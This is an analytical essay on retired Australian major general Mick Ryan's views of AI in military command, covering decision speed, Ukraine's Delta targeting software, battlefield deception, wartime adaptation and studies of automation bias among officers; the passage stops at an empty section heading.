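# Mick Ryan on AI in Military Command and the Speed of War

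## Mick Ryan, military command and the time scales of war

Mick Ryan is a retired major general of the Australian Army who writes about strategy, military technology and the war in Ukraine. He wants armed forces to adopt AI quickly so that commanders can see, plan and learn faster, and he also wants humans to keep making the major decisions of war. Both views rest on the idea that a modern war takes place on several time scales at once, from the milliseconds in which a computer reacts to the decades of a rivalry between states.

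Ryan spent 35 years in the army. The Lowy Institute's profile lists deployments to East Timor, Iraq and southern Afghanistan, and a posting as a strategist on the United States Joint Staff in the Pentagon. He commanded at every level from platoon to brigade, according to CSIS's profile, and from 2018 he ran the Australian Defence College, which educates the country's officers. He retired on 27 February 2022, three days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. His first book, *War Transformed*, came out the same month. He followed it with *White Sun War*, a novel about a war over Taiwan, in 2023, and *The War for Ukraine*, on strategy and adaptation, in 2024.

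The Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, announced in July 2024 that Ryan would be its Senior Fellow for Military Studies. He is also an adjunct fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. He publishes much of his current writing in his newsletter, *Futura Doctrina*, which combines a weekly survey of the world's wars with essays on military history and technology. In July 2026 he told its readers that he had finished a doctorate on the uses of historical military fiction.

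He also advises companies and organisations with a stake in what he writes about. The Australian Army Research Centre's biography lists the American drone maker Skydio, the Australian defence venture capital firm Beaten Zone, the defence information company Janes, the Useful Fiction company and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington body concerned with technology and national rivalry. In *Modern war and the systemic learning deficit in Western military institutions*, his June 2026 paper for Lowy, Ryan asks the Australian government for tax incentives for investment in local drone manufacturing, a policy from which a defence venture fund could profit. The biography lists his roles openly, and he worked out the main argument of *War Transformed* while still in the military, but his advice on what to buy still calls for more scrutiny than his account of how headquarters work.

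### Command and the decision cycle

Suppose a brigade of about 4,000 soldiers is holding a stretch of front. At four in the morning, an enemy armoured column breaks through between two of its battalions. The headquarters receives drone video, radio calls from frightened company commanders and an intelligence report that contradicts both.

Command is the authority and responsibility to direct military forces, including answering for the result. In this headquarters, only the brigade commander has it. The staff officers work out courses of action, which are alternative plans for the commander to compare: attack the column's flank, block the road ahead of it, or pull both battalions back behind a river. A program might predict the column's route or rank the three plans. Such a program is decision support, meaning software that informs or recommends a decision that a human then makes. If the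 flank attack fails, the commander answers for it, whatever the program recommended.

The headquarters now observes the breakthrough, makes sense of it, decides and acts, then observes the result and starts again. Soldiers usually call this decision cycle the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a term that comes from the American air force colonel John Boyd. Ryan traced its history in *Adaptation for a New Geopolitical Era*, a speech at the Australian National University in early 2025. Boyd wanted to gain advantage by reacting and manoeuvring faster than an opponent. The mature form of the loop appeared in a 1978 briefing, and by 1989 his ideas had reached the US Marine Corps manual *Warfighting*. Ryan treats the loop as the best-known example of an adaptive cycle, a way of learning from contact with an enemy, which implies that a headquarters gains little by going through it quickly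 if it learns nothing.

The brigade's fight belongs to the tactical level of war, the level of battles. A general who commands several such formations works at the operational level, the level of campaigns, and may prefer to let the brigade give ground and keep fresh troops for an offensive elsewhere. At the strategic level, the government sets war aims and policy, and might consider whether to strike the enemy's reserves across an international border. Higher levels traditionally had more time to decide, from hours for a brigade commander to days or weeks for a cabinet.

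### What AI changes about war, in Ryan's view

Military writers in the tradition of the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz distinguish the nature of war from its character. Its nature is the violence, chance, friction and contest between human wills that all wars share. Its character is how people fight in a given period, and with what weapons, organisations and methods.

After *War Transformed* appeared, Ryan told the Indian defence magazine Force, "I don't think AI changes the nature of war." In that interview, *There is a Need for More Integration of Knowledge*, he expected war to remain a human activity "for at least the foreseeable future", but he was equally sure that AI would change its character. It would help networks of sensors tell one object from another, support planning and decisions, and alter logistics and personnel management. The brigade could find the column in minutes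 instead of an hour, but the people in its headquarters would be just as afraid, and the enemy commander would still be trying to deceive them.

This is close to the standard view in Ryan's profession. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, reaches the same conclusion in almost the same terms. An essay on The Forge, an Australian defence website, acknowledges that AI has led many people to doubt it, but argues that no algorithm can predict the outcome of something as disorderly as war. Ryan still holds this view, and he opened the 2026 Lowy paper with a passage in which the historian Max Boot says that technology does not change war's essential nature.

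However, the distinction doesn't establish whether a person should make a particular decision, which needs a separate argument. If war is defined as a clash of human wills, a machine cannot change its nature by definition. And a war could remain human in that sense, with human aims and human deaths, while software chose every target.

### A "new appreciation of time"

In *War Transformed*, Ryan argues that a technological lead rarely lasts, because rivals soon have the same equipment. A longer advantage, he says, comes from the ideas, institutions and educated people that put the equipment to use. He names seven trends, the first of which is a new appreciation of time. The others are the battle of signatures (the heat, noise and radio emissions that sensors use to find a force); new forms of mass built on cheap autonomous systems; more integrated thinking and action; human-machine teaming;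 the fight to influence populations; and national resilience, above all in supply chains.

Ryan takes his vocabulary of time from Robert Leonhard, an American colonel who wrote *Fighting by Minutes*. Leonhard held that time in war can be observed, measured and manipulated, and he gave it four characteristics, which a review on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, lists as duration, frequency, sequence and opportunity. All four are present in the breakthrough. Duration is how long the battle, or the war, goes on. Frequency is the pace at which events reach the headquarters. Sequence is the order of events. Blowing the bridge before the second battalion has crossed is a different plan from blowing it afterwards. Opportunity is the hour in which the column has outrun its own air defences and is easy to hit. Ryan gives most weight to duration and frequency.

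He explained frequency most fully in *The Clock Is Ticking*, a 2022 commentary for CSIS on Australia's defence review. Social media and linked military and civilian sensors let commanders learn what is happening sooner, and faster weapons let them act on it sooner. In Ukraine, he wrote, the time from "detection to destruction" had fallen to as little as 90 seconds, and was normally three to five minutes. That interval covers most of the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. He also wrote that Chinese officers and scholars were designing forces to exploit such speed. They aim to paralyse the system that holds an enemy's forces together so that the enemy can no longer resist, and they expect AI to speed up every part of that attack.

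Ryan worries that frequency squeezes the three levels of war together. If the brigade can find the enemy's reserves across the border and hit them within five minutes, this five-minute tactical opportunity raises a strategic question that a cabinet would once have discussed for a week. Political leaders and senior commanders lose the time to think through their options. There is also less warning before a war.

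So far this sounds like an argument for doing everything faster. Ryan attaches two caveats to it, and they change its meaning.

Speed helps only if it exceeds the adversary's, and it costs money and exhausts people. In an invented example, the brigade's staff need an hour to sort out the reports, two hours to plan and issue orders, and three hours to move troops into position, so the flank attack begins at ten. If software cuts the planning to twenty minutes, the attack begins at 8.20. Planning is then six times as fast, but the whole response is only a little more than a quarter shorter, because moving the troops still takes three hours. The 100 minutes saved may decide the battle if enemy reinforcements arrive at nine, but they only widen the margin if the reinforcements arrive at noon. If the enemy column will not outrun its air defences until ten, attacking earlier is worse. Ryan writes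 that acting at the right time "will always be more important than acting at speed". He prefers to talk about tempo, a pace that a force can raise or lower as it needs.

*The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat*, an essay in The Strategy Bridge, similarly argues, against the popular reading of Boyd, that interrupting an opponent's loop takes a well-timed action, not necessarily a faster one. Its best example is General Douglas MacArthur's rush into North Korea in 1950, when speed at one level of war caused disaster at another. The advance drew China into the war and led to a run of defeats in November and December.

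The other caveat is duration. Ryan thinks the democracies are in a contest with Russia and China that may last as long as the Cold War did, so forces capable of "microsecond activities" have to serve strategies that span decades. In the Force interview, he said that forces will fight in milliseconds with AI and in seconds with hypersonic weapons (missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound) and autonomous systems, and that they will compete over decades with "techno authoritarian" states, while news and electoral cycles run on their own schedules. A decade contains about 300 billion milliseconds, and no single decision cycle or kind of institution can work across that range.

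Ryan therefore argues for more than faster decisions. A government that shortened every decision would do well on the first two time scales and badly on the third, where he calls for strategic patience among citizens as well as leaders. The scholar Olivier Schmitt similarly argues that Western states have prized speed at the expense of patience since 1989, according to a review published by IRSEM, the French defence ministry's research institute. *Owning Time*, an article from the Australian Army Research Centre, also advises the army to seek advantage over a particular adversary rather than pursue speed everywhere.

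Many of the remedies Ryan proposes in the CSIS commentary do not involve computers. He wants the Department of Defence to delegate more decisions, use fewer committees, choose different leaders and accept good equipment now rather than wait for excellent equipment. He calls the spread of new headquarters the greatest obstacle to timely decisions in Australian defence. If he is right, the department could buy every available planning tool and still make decisions slowly.

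Ryan does not explain how to settle conflicts between the time scales. In the Force interview he says only that "we have to somehow balance all these". A brigade commander who sees a five-minute opportunity to strike across the border needs to know beforehand whether she has the authority to take it, and she cannot learn that from a general appreciation of time.

Some writers make a more radical forecast of "hyper-war", in which machines run the decision cycle so fast that humans hardly take part. In *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), James Lacey writes that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, could push war beyond the speed of human thought. Even so, he expects victory to depend on the commander's stated intent and on military education, a view close to Ryan's.

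### How reviewers received the book

Frank Hoffman (2023), a researcher at the US National Defense University, praised *War Transformed* in *Joint Force Quarterly* for its attention to human and cognitive factors, a welcome change from the American habit of starting with technology. He called its treatment of AI and human-machine integration "forward leaning". He also noted that Ryan's recommendations are generic, and advised teachers to supplement the book with articles on specific technologies. Hoffman was a sympathetic reviewer, and his endorsement appears on the publisher's page for the book.

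Other reviewers criticised the book's generality more sharply. The team at Wavell Room, a British military website, liked the book but wrote that it sometimes felt like an extended literature review, without enough of the deductions a writer of Ryan's experience could have offered. They also noted that Ryan had cited Russia's battalion tactical groups as resilient and deadly, a judgement that the invasion of Ukraine cast doubt on within weeks. The Cove's review described the thesis that technology alone will not decide wars as neither new nor especially contentious, though worth repeating.

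Rob Johnson, director of the Changing Character of War Centre at Oxford, disputed the weight Ryan gave to technology. In *The future of war*, a review for Engelsberg Ideas, he agreed that motivated soldiers had mattered most in Ukraine's defence, but pointed out that the defence would have been weaker without advanced anti-tank and air defence weapons, Western surveillance and long-range artillery. But he was also surprised that such a human-centred book looked ahead to a time when pilots and infantry might disappear. Johnson expected people to stay in the front line because remote systems depend on communications that an enemy can attack.

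The later course of the war strengthens Johnson's first point. In his 2026 Lowy paper, Ryan describes massed drones as a "decisive element" of Ukrainian ground attacks. He can answer that drones support his thesis, since both sides have them and the advantage goes to whoever organises around them. In *Chaos and Interregnum*, an early 2026 episode of the podcast Technology and Security, he said that each Ukrainian front-line brigade he visits has one or two drone battalions, while the Australian Army has one in total. That reply is fair, but it still gives technology a larger role than reviewers found in the book in 2022.

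Heather Venable gave Ryan's discussion of time its closest reading, in Air University's review of *War Transformed*. She approved of his refusal to embrace hyper-war, but noted that the discussion fills only five pages and that his claim that speed can extend the strategic reach of military action comes with only vague references to cyber and information war. Her sharpest criticism was that Ryan asks military education to adapt almost constantly but offers no compelling examples of how he changed the Australian Defence College, his last command, especially in preparing officers to use AI.

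## What Ryan expects AI to do for commanders and planners

Ryan made the case for AI in headquarters in *Human-Machine Teaming for Future Ground Forces* (2018), four years before *War Transformed*. The study, written for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments in Washington, predicted that by mid-century armies would use tens of thousands of robots and AI would shape their commanders' decisions. The robots arrived decades earlier than predicted, and in June 2026 alone, Ukrainian troops logged more than 200,000 drone strikes, according to *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. AI's influence on commanders is harder to measure, and most of Ryan's later writing on the subject is about what that influence should be.

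### The human bottleneck

Ryan gave his reasons in *How to Plan for the Coming Era of Human-Machine Teaming*, a Defense One article that accompanied the study. Armies were adding sensors and communication links, so more and more information was reaching people who could read no faster than before. "The slowest element in decision-making is becoming the human decision maker," he wrote.

Suppose the headquarters of the brigade in the four o'clock breakthrough receives 90 reports an hour, and its staff can read and compare 60. After four hours, 120 reports lie unread, and one of them may give the position of the column's fuel trucks. Another drone would make the backlog grow faster. More officers would help, but would make the headquarters bigger and easier for the enemy to find. Software that merges duplicate reports and puts the urgent ones first reduces the backlog without adding staff.

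Faster decisions would not shorten the brigade's three-hour move, and the bottleneck may also shift rather than disappear. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, expects staffs with AI to spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it and judging how uncertain it is. That is a better use of experienced officers' time, but people still have to do this work, and it is slow.

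Ryan treated AI as one part of human-machine teaming, which means organising people, robots and AI to do a task together. Robots would take over dull, dirty and dangerous jobs such as moving supplies and repairing vehicles, while AI would help people cope with large amounts of information. He also included human augmentation, which aims to make people faster, stronger or smarter. His example was a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that used neuroscience and statistical modelling to speed up learning.

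Ryan warned that an infantry soldier who controls several air and ground robots while fighting alongside other people would carry a severe mental load. Robots would then create some of the overload that AI is meant to relieve. He also expected more and more functions to exceed human understanding, so that armies might have to delegate them to machines. That early remark is in tension with his later insistence on human control.

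### What the software replaces

In *War*, a 2025 ChinaTalk podcast interview, the host Jordan Schneider asked Ryan what would persuade him, as a commander, to hand more decisions to an automated system. Ryan listed things that digital command platforms in Ukraine and elsewhere already do.

The simplest use is a map that updates itself with friendly and enemy positions. It replaces soldiers who listen to the radio and mark a map by hand, and it saves time at the start of the decision cycle, when the brigade is still working out where everyone is. The platforms also hold data on friendly and enemy units, including their weapons and the weapons' ranges. A planner no longer has to call each battery or look up a table to find out which guns can hit the road ahead of the column. Officers can also contact neighbouring units they could not have reached by radio.

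Ryan also said that software can support a plan with data that the staff have forgotten or would not normally consult. In the brigade, this might be an engineer's note from last month that the bridge cannot carry a tank. The staff would not have to remember the note or search the files for it, and the software may help more by preventing a mistake than by saving time.

AI could save the most planning time in wargaming. Staff officers traditionally test a course of action by talking it through move by move, with one of them playing the enemy. This is slow, so a staff in a hurry may test one plan properly and accept the others with little scrutiny. Ryan wants software to run many options quickly, so that people don't have to do it by hand "when you're tired, wet, hungry, and under threat".

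He also credited these systems with shortening the kill chain by replacing a series of radio calls between whoever sees a target and whoever can hit it. He said others are applying the same methods to the evacuation and treatment of casualties, which they call the "live chain". Faster evacuation matters a good deal to a brigade commander, though it gets far less attention than the kill chain.

Ryan credited all this to "digitization and bespoke AI" together, but a self-updating map and a table of weapon ranges can work without AI if an army has a network and a well-kept database. AI has more to offer recall and rapid wargaming. An army could therefore get several of these benefits by putting its data in order. In his 2025 speech on adaptation, Ryan described military data scattered across different formats, security classifications and firewalls, and suggested that soldiers in the field might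 have to check their data each morning the way they clean their weapons.

### Delta and the kill chain in Ukraine

Ukraine's Delta software offers a test of the map and the kill chain. For *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, New York Times reporters Méheut and Konovalova (2026) watched it at work in an underground command post. Delta combines drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images on a shared map. When a Russian soldier ran along a tree line, a red frame appeared around him on the screen. A duty officer logged his coordinates, which put a marker on every nearby unit's map, and within minutes three attack drones were on their way. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and the video of the attack to two other drone teams.

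A battalion chief of staff told the reporters that it once took at least 20 minutes to get from a unit's report of an enemy position to the first artillery rounds, and that it now takes three to five. This is one officer's estimate. In 2022, Ryan had already given three to five minutes as the normal time from detection to destruction, so either some units were that fast four years earlier or the two figures cover different intervals.

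The reporters attribute the gain to joining reconnaissance and strike tools in one system, and AI's own share is hard to isolate. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) reported that Delta's AI detects enemy equipment in an average of 2.2 seconds, with 70% accuracy. In August 2026 Janes, which Ryan advises, relayed a ministry statement that Ukraine's automated detection finds 70% of all targets in real time. These may be different measures, and neither shows how often the software flags something harmless. The benefit of automated detection is that nobody has to watch every screen. Making it faster would hardly shorten a three-minute kill chain, since 2.2 seconds is only about 1% of it.

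The number of screens the AI covers is also unclear. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says Delta carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, while Janes reports the detection system processes more than 100,000 a month. If both sources count streams the same way, the AI examines roughly one in twenty. The ministry's monthly total of confirmed hits nearly doubled between January and June 2026. But that total comes from a programme that rewards units for hits, and a larger supply of drones would also raise it.

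Delta keeps its data on servers abroad, which protects the data from Russian missiles but causes trouble where the internet is poor, as CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* points out. The ministry has also built a chatbot, SPECTR, that answers commanders' questions from Delta's data, but as of August 2026 commanders had not yet tried it when planning attacks. Ukraine therefore provides good evidence about finding and striking targets, but little about choosing between plans.

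### Visibility and surprise

Delta performs intelligence fusion, combining reports from many sensors and sources into one picture of the situation. Some soldiers think the picture is now nearly complete. Small Wars Journal (2025) quotes Valery Zaluzhny, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, on the "absolute transparency" that has produced a zone of death 10 to 15 kilometres wide along the front. Some analysts go further and say large-scale manoeuvre has become impossible.

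Ryan told ChinaTalk that the battlefield is more visible than ever but that calling it transparent is "a terrible fallacy". Russian troops had just pushed 20 kilometres through the Ukrainian front north of Pokrovsk. He had also served in Afghanistan, which he called the most densely surveilled battlefield before Ukraine, and the enemy there still regularly surprised his side.

Ryan and Clint Hinote, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, explain the objection more fully in *The Character of Future War to 2030*, a 2024 paper for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). They write that no sensor can look into an opponent's mind. A headquarters should trust its technology until somebody turns information into a claim about the enemy's intentions, and then become suspicious. The fused picture in the brigade's headquarters might correctly show thirty tanks on the western road without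 showing whether they are the main attack or a feint.

Hinote and Ryan's best example is Ukraine's offensive into the Russian region of Kursk in August 2024. The Ukrainians concealed the movement of the assault force, its stockpiles and its supporting air defence and electronic warfare units. It also helped that the Russians assumed an army under heavy pressure elsewhere was unlikely to attack. Hinote and Ryan want every headquarters to require an alternative analysis before it settles on a plan, which uses up some of the time the software saved.

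Ryan expects AI to help the deceiver as well as the observer. In *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), he and the American strategist Peter Singer give a reason the deceiver might gain more. A force has full data about itself, so it can model how it looks to enemy sensors and train algorithms to confuse them, while the enemy must work from incomplete and possibly false data. Generative AI can also produce fake images, video, text and equipment sounds. Deceivers will try to fool the algorithm as well as the commander who relies on it. A decoy that would never fool a soldier looking through binoculars might still work if it fools the program that marks targets on the screen. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) likewise advises the US military to look for ways to use AI in deception.

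Ryan's disagreement with Zaluzhny is partly about distance from the front. Zaluzhny seems largely right about the area close to it, since Méheut and Konovalova report that Ukraine's drones have nearly halted Russian advances. Ryan's argument is stronger at the operational level, where Kursk showed that an army can still hide the purpose of a large force. Commanders who assume that seeing the front clearly means they also understand the enemy's operational plans will be overconfident.

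### Learning faster than the enemy

Ryan's most developed idea for using AI is in adaptation, which means learning from a war and changing equipment, organisation and methods while it goes on. In the 2025 speech he divided adaptation into five tasks: knowing the environment, forming a view of what will succeed there, making changes that bring the force closer to that view, storing and sharing what it learns, and measuring the results.

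AI could help with each. Suppose one brigade's drones start to crash because the Russians have begun jamming a new frequency. Another brigade met the same problem last week and solved it, but its report is in a different format on a different network. Software that reads both reports could connect them within the hour. Hinote and Ryan recommend algorithms that watch the battlefield, recognise when a pattern changes and suggest a response. The tools for tactical units would have to be simple enough for hungry and exhausted people, and able to work when cut off from the main network. (A footnote in this part of the paper refers to *War Transformed* as "my book", which suggests that Ryan drafted at least some of it.)

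Speed is important because lessons quickly go out of date. In his full 2025 report, SCSP's *Adaptation War*, Ryan draws on interviews with Ukrainian personnel to show that drone software often changes daily, drone technology and tactics change every week or two, and Russian battlefield tactics change every two to three months. An army that takes six months to approve a lessons report will be teaching its soldiers to counter tactics the enemy has already changed.

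Ryan also proposes attacking the enemy's ability to learn, which he calls counter-adaptation. It would target each of the five tasks. Deception would reduce the enemy's awareness, and false signals would encourage a wrong view of what works. Other operations would obstruct the enemy's process for making changes, corrupt the lessons they collect and disrupt their measurement of results. Russian officers already fear reporting failure, and Ryan would reinforce that fear. He thinks counter-adaptation is urgent because Russia, China, Iran and North Korea now share lessons with one another.

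Ryan's worst case is that an enemy secretly corrupts the AI a force uses to learn, so that the force adapts in the wrong direction, and faster than before. He also worries that soldiers won't trust the tools, or that learning software will be funded last. He presented the whole scheme as a hypothesis, and the rapid changes he cited in drones and jamming are not examples of AI managing lessons. Counter-adaptation, or disrupting an enemy's learning, is even less proven because it is hard to tell from outside whether the enemy has learned the wrong thing.

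Ryan nevertheless ranks the speed of learning above AI or drones as a transformation of war. In *Adaptation War*, a short paper for SCSP's defence series, he calls the contest intellectual, not technological. He applies the argument in *War Transformed* that technological leads are short-lived to drones, where a lead may now last only weeks. In the full report of the same title, he asks whether this amounts to a revolution in military affairs, the historians' term for a cluster of new technologies, organisations and ideas that changes how armies fight. He answers "quite possibly", because the crucial element in most such revolutions has been conceptual, but says he has no definitive proof.

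His historical argument is weaker than his reasoning about drones. He writes that revolutionary change has generally come when a nation altered how fast it adapts or how frequently it operates. But his examples, which include the German invasion of France in 1940 and the American offensive in Kuwait in 1991, show forces operating faster than their enemies rather than learning faster. The things he ranks also overlap, because he credits networked sensors, big data and AI with much of today's faster learning.

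The history of Delta supports him better on the need for new organisations and concepts. Volunteers began building it after 2014, but for years the Ukrainian army largely resisted it and kept to paper maps and radios. The army got little from a useful program because it didn't want to reorganise around it. The invasion of 2022 changed that, and in August 2025 the defence minister signed a decree to introduce Delta at every level of the armed forces, Janes reported. Ryan makes a similar point about drones, arguing that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Force and Russia's Rubicon centre matter because they combine drone operations, electronic warfare and learning. Ukraine's force is also meant to give industry better feedback from the battlefield.

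### AI in the planning room

Ryan proposes using AI in operational and strategic planning, where there is much less evidence than there is for finding targets. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises from July 2025 in which American officers planned with Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The more telling one was on 18 July at the US Army War College, in a wargame about the Pacific for officers on a theatre staff course. Because of earlier experiments, the organisers discouraged the team from using AI at first. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits, and the players took thirty minutes to notice. Even then, one of them deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. They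 attribute the players' behaviour to anchoring, in which the first proposal limits what everyone considers afterwards, and to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

In the other exercise, on 1 July, army strategists in training had to propose a policy response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, and neither the students nor Donovan brought it up, though the lead facilitator thought they should have considered it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot, by its design, make the imaginative leap that an unprecedented situation requires.

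That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The students missed Taiwan too, and one omission by one model doesn't show that all such models share the same limit. GPT-4o was already more than a year old and is now several generations behind. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and they don't measure speed or compare the quality of plans made with and without AI. The anchoring episode will probably stay relevant longer, because it concerns how people behave when they see a fluent plan early, and a better model will produce a more convincing plan.

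Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* offers some evidence on the other side. It describes a wargame at the US Army Command and General Staff College in November 2025 in which AI raised throughput and helped novice planners apply doctrine more deeply. Like the other report, it gives no figures, and it advocates making AI-based wargames the default in the college's planning exercises. The two reports are compatible, because AI can make a staff faster and still fix its attention on a bad plan.

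Much may depend on whether planners think a problem through before they consult AI. Wilcox and Metcalf advise them to do so, and to put the AI aside whenever they lose their grasp of the plan, partly because routine reliance could weaken their judgement. Ryan's version of rapid wargaming can fit this advice if the brigade's staff draw up the flank attack, the roadblock and the withdrawal themselves, then use software to look for the flaws in each. But he argues for the software because staff officers are tired, wet, hungry and under threat, and people in that state will struggle to notice that a plan depends on trucks the brigade does not have.

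## Overreliance, lost judgement and escalation

Ryan worries about what this software will do to its users. On *Technology and Security* in early 2026, he said the hope is that AI will extend human cognition by helping planners pay attention, search and develop more courses of action while they keep thinking for themselves. He suspected the reality might be closer to social media, whose users have largely given up trying to tell real from fake. Future generations might "subcontract" their thinking to AI and lose the ability, as people lose a language they don't practice.

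The comparison with social media is loose, because someone who shares a false post usually suffers no consequences, while an officer who believes a false report may lose a battalion. But in both cases people gradually get into the habit of not checking, with each convenient answer, without deciding to stop.

Ryan's remedy is to sustain and build critical thinking while AI agents help with planning. He introduced it with the word "somehow" and gave no method. The closest he came was describing "technology for strategists", a set of courses he created at the War College on what technologies such as hypersonics and quantum mean for policy and strategy. That partly answers Venable's complaint that *War Transformed* had no good examples of how he changed military education. But learning what a technology means for strategy doesn't give students practice in planning without it.

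### Three ways to reach the wrong bridge

Suppose the program in the brigade's headquarters recommends the flank attack, along a route that crosses a bridge too weak for tanks. An engineer's note about the bridge is in the files, but the program has not processed it.

An operations officer who could find the note in five minutes but doesn't look, because the plan seems finished, is showing automation bias. A second officer reads the note but doesn't see that it ruins the plan. She has planned every attack of her career with software, and has lost the skill of judging a recommendation or never acquired it. A third officer has the skill and suspects a problem with the bridge, but the orders must go out in two minutes, which is too little time to find the note.

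All three officers send the tanks to the same bridge. Training officers to check would get them to read the note, but it would not help someone who lacks the skill to interpret it, which takes years of practice to build. Neither training nor practice helps an officer who has run out of time. Ryan's comparison with an unpractised language is about lost skill, while most of the experiments are about automation bias.

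### How often people accept bad advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew a lot. A short course on AI could therefore lead some officers to rely on it too much, if it makes them more confident but teaches them little.

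Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same exercise to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Counting only trials with wrong advice, the adjusted estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been through extensive testing, but this made almost no difference to the civilians.

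This evidence is encouraging but narrow. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against the civilians' 52%, which is little better than guessing. The gap in automation bias remained after an adjustment for this difference. The civilian data were three years older. The experiment could not detect errors of omission, in which people miss a danger because the machine gave no alert. The cadets were also answering a 12-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit, under very different conditions from those in a headquarters at four in the morning.

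Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is harder to trust. Their totals of 516 and 1,592 trials are almost exactly what the design would produce if they counted every easy round with AI advice, including rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, some of the people counted as rejecting the AI's advice had kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed.

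Rejecting a system's correct advice can also be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues say the crew had dismissed their combat system's correct identification of it. The opposite error, trusting a system that was wrong, contributed to two accidents with Patriot air defence missiles that killed three people in 2003. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to faulty automated identification and partly to an organisation that relied on the automated settings by default.

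A more accurate program does not necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If a program is wrong one time in ten and the staff catch nine out of ten errors, they miss an error in one recommendation in a hundred. If a better program is wrong one time in fifty, but the staff have stopped expecting errors and catch only half, they miss just as many.

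*AI for Military Decision-Making*, an April 2025 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that language models can present wrong information confidently, invent justifications and make users more willing to accept a bad recommendation. It also warns of overreliance in extreme situations, when commanders tolerate more risk.

The brief recommends that commanders decide when and where their staff may use such systems, that operators of systems used in lethal operations pass examinations, and that units renew their certification regularly. An officer in each unit would record the system's flaws and its users' mistakes, much as the services already record accidents. This may be the most useful proposal for the brigade, because the staff would know how often the program had been wrong. But most of these measures address automation bias, and an officer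 qualified to operate a planning program may still be unable to plan without it.

### Losing the skill

In February 2026, Ryan's newsletter published *AI and Critical Thinking* by Frank Hoffman, its first guest contributor, who had praised *War Transformed*. Hoffman (2026) fears that students who rely heavily on generative AI will become officers with "flabby thinking" who are less able to challenge a machine's output.

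Hoffman is otherwise optimistic. He expects properly prepared officers with AI to do better than a team without it, as long as the human commander remains the dominant partner. He also thinks a good language model could challenge groupthink in staffs where people defer to rank. For example, a captain worried about his career may hesitate to tell the brigade commander that her favourite plan depends on a weak bridge, but a model has no career at risk. Hoffman's optimism is mostly about officers who already know how to think, and his fear is about later ones, so he could be right about both. But he gives no test results here to support his expectations.

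Hoffman cites a study by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University as evidence that chatbots may reduce critical thinking, but the study supports a more modest claim. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people in many occupations who used generative AI at work at least weekly, and collected 936 examples of tasks. For each task, participants reported whether they had thought critically and whether mental activities such as analysing and evaluating took more or less effort than without AI.

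Participants in the survey by Lee and colleagues reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples, and generally reported using less effort. Those who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in themselves reported more. Lee and colleagues say that their analysis does not establish causation, and that participants sometimes confused using less effort with thinking less critically. The sample was also young and comfortable with technology. Most importantly, nobody tested the participants' reasoning before and after months of using AI, so the survey can't show whether they lost any skill.

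More reassuringly, Microsoft Research reports from the survey that people check more thoroughly when the stakes are high, as they are in a brigade attack. But Lee and colleagues also cite what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation. Machines take over the routine cases in which people used to practise their judgement, and leave the exceptions to people who are out of practice. A captain who has let software write her routine movement orders for two years may check the flank attack carefully but not know what to look for.

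The historian Lawrence Freedman gives a more everyday example in his foreword to *Human, Machine, War* (2025), edited by Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie. Satellite navigation became so reliable that drivers stopped buying printed maps, and when it fails they are "more helpless than before". In war the enemy will try to disable an army's software, so the army has good reason to practise without it even if skill loss turns out to be slight.

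In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) propose more specific remedies than Ryan does. They argue that officers develop *coup d'œil*, Clausewitz's term for a commander's rapid grasp of a confused situation, by repeatedly making their own judgements. They want military academies to make officers write down their reasoning for later audit, appoint people to contest plans and keep a fallback that works without computers.

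Their evidence is less convincing than their remedies. They write that people in high-stakes operations accept automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time even when the advice is demonstrably wrong. That is many times the cadets' 8.3%, so the rate probably depends heavily on the task. Nobody has measured it for a brigade staff choosing between plans, or followed officers long enough to see whether their judgement declines.

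### When there is no time to judge

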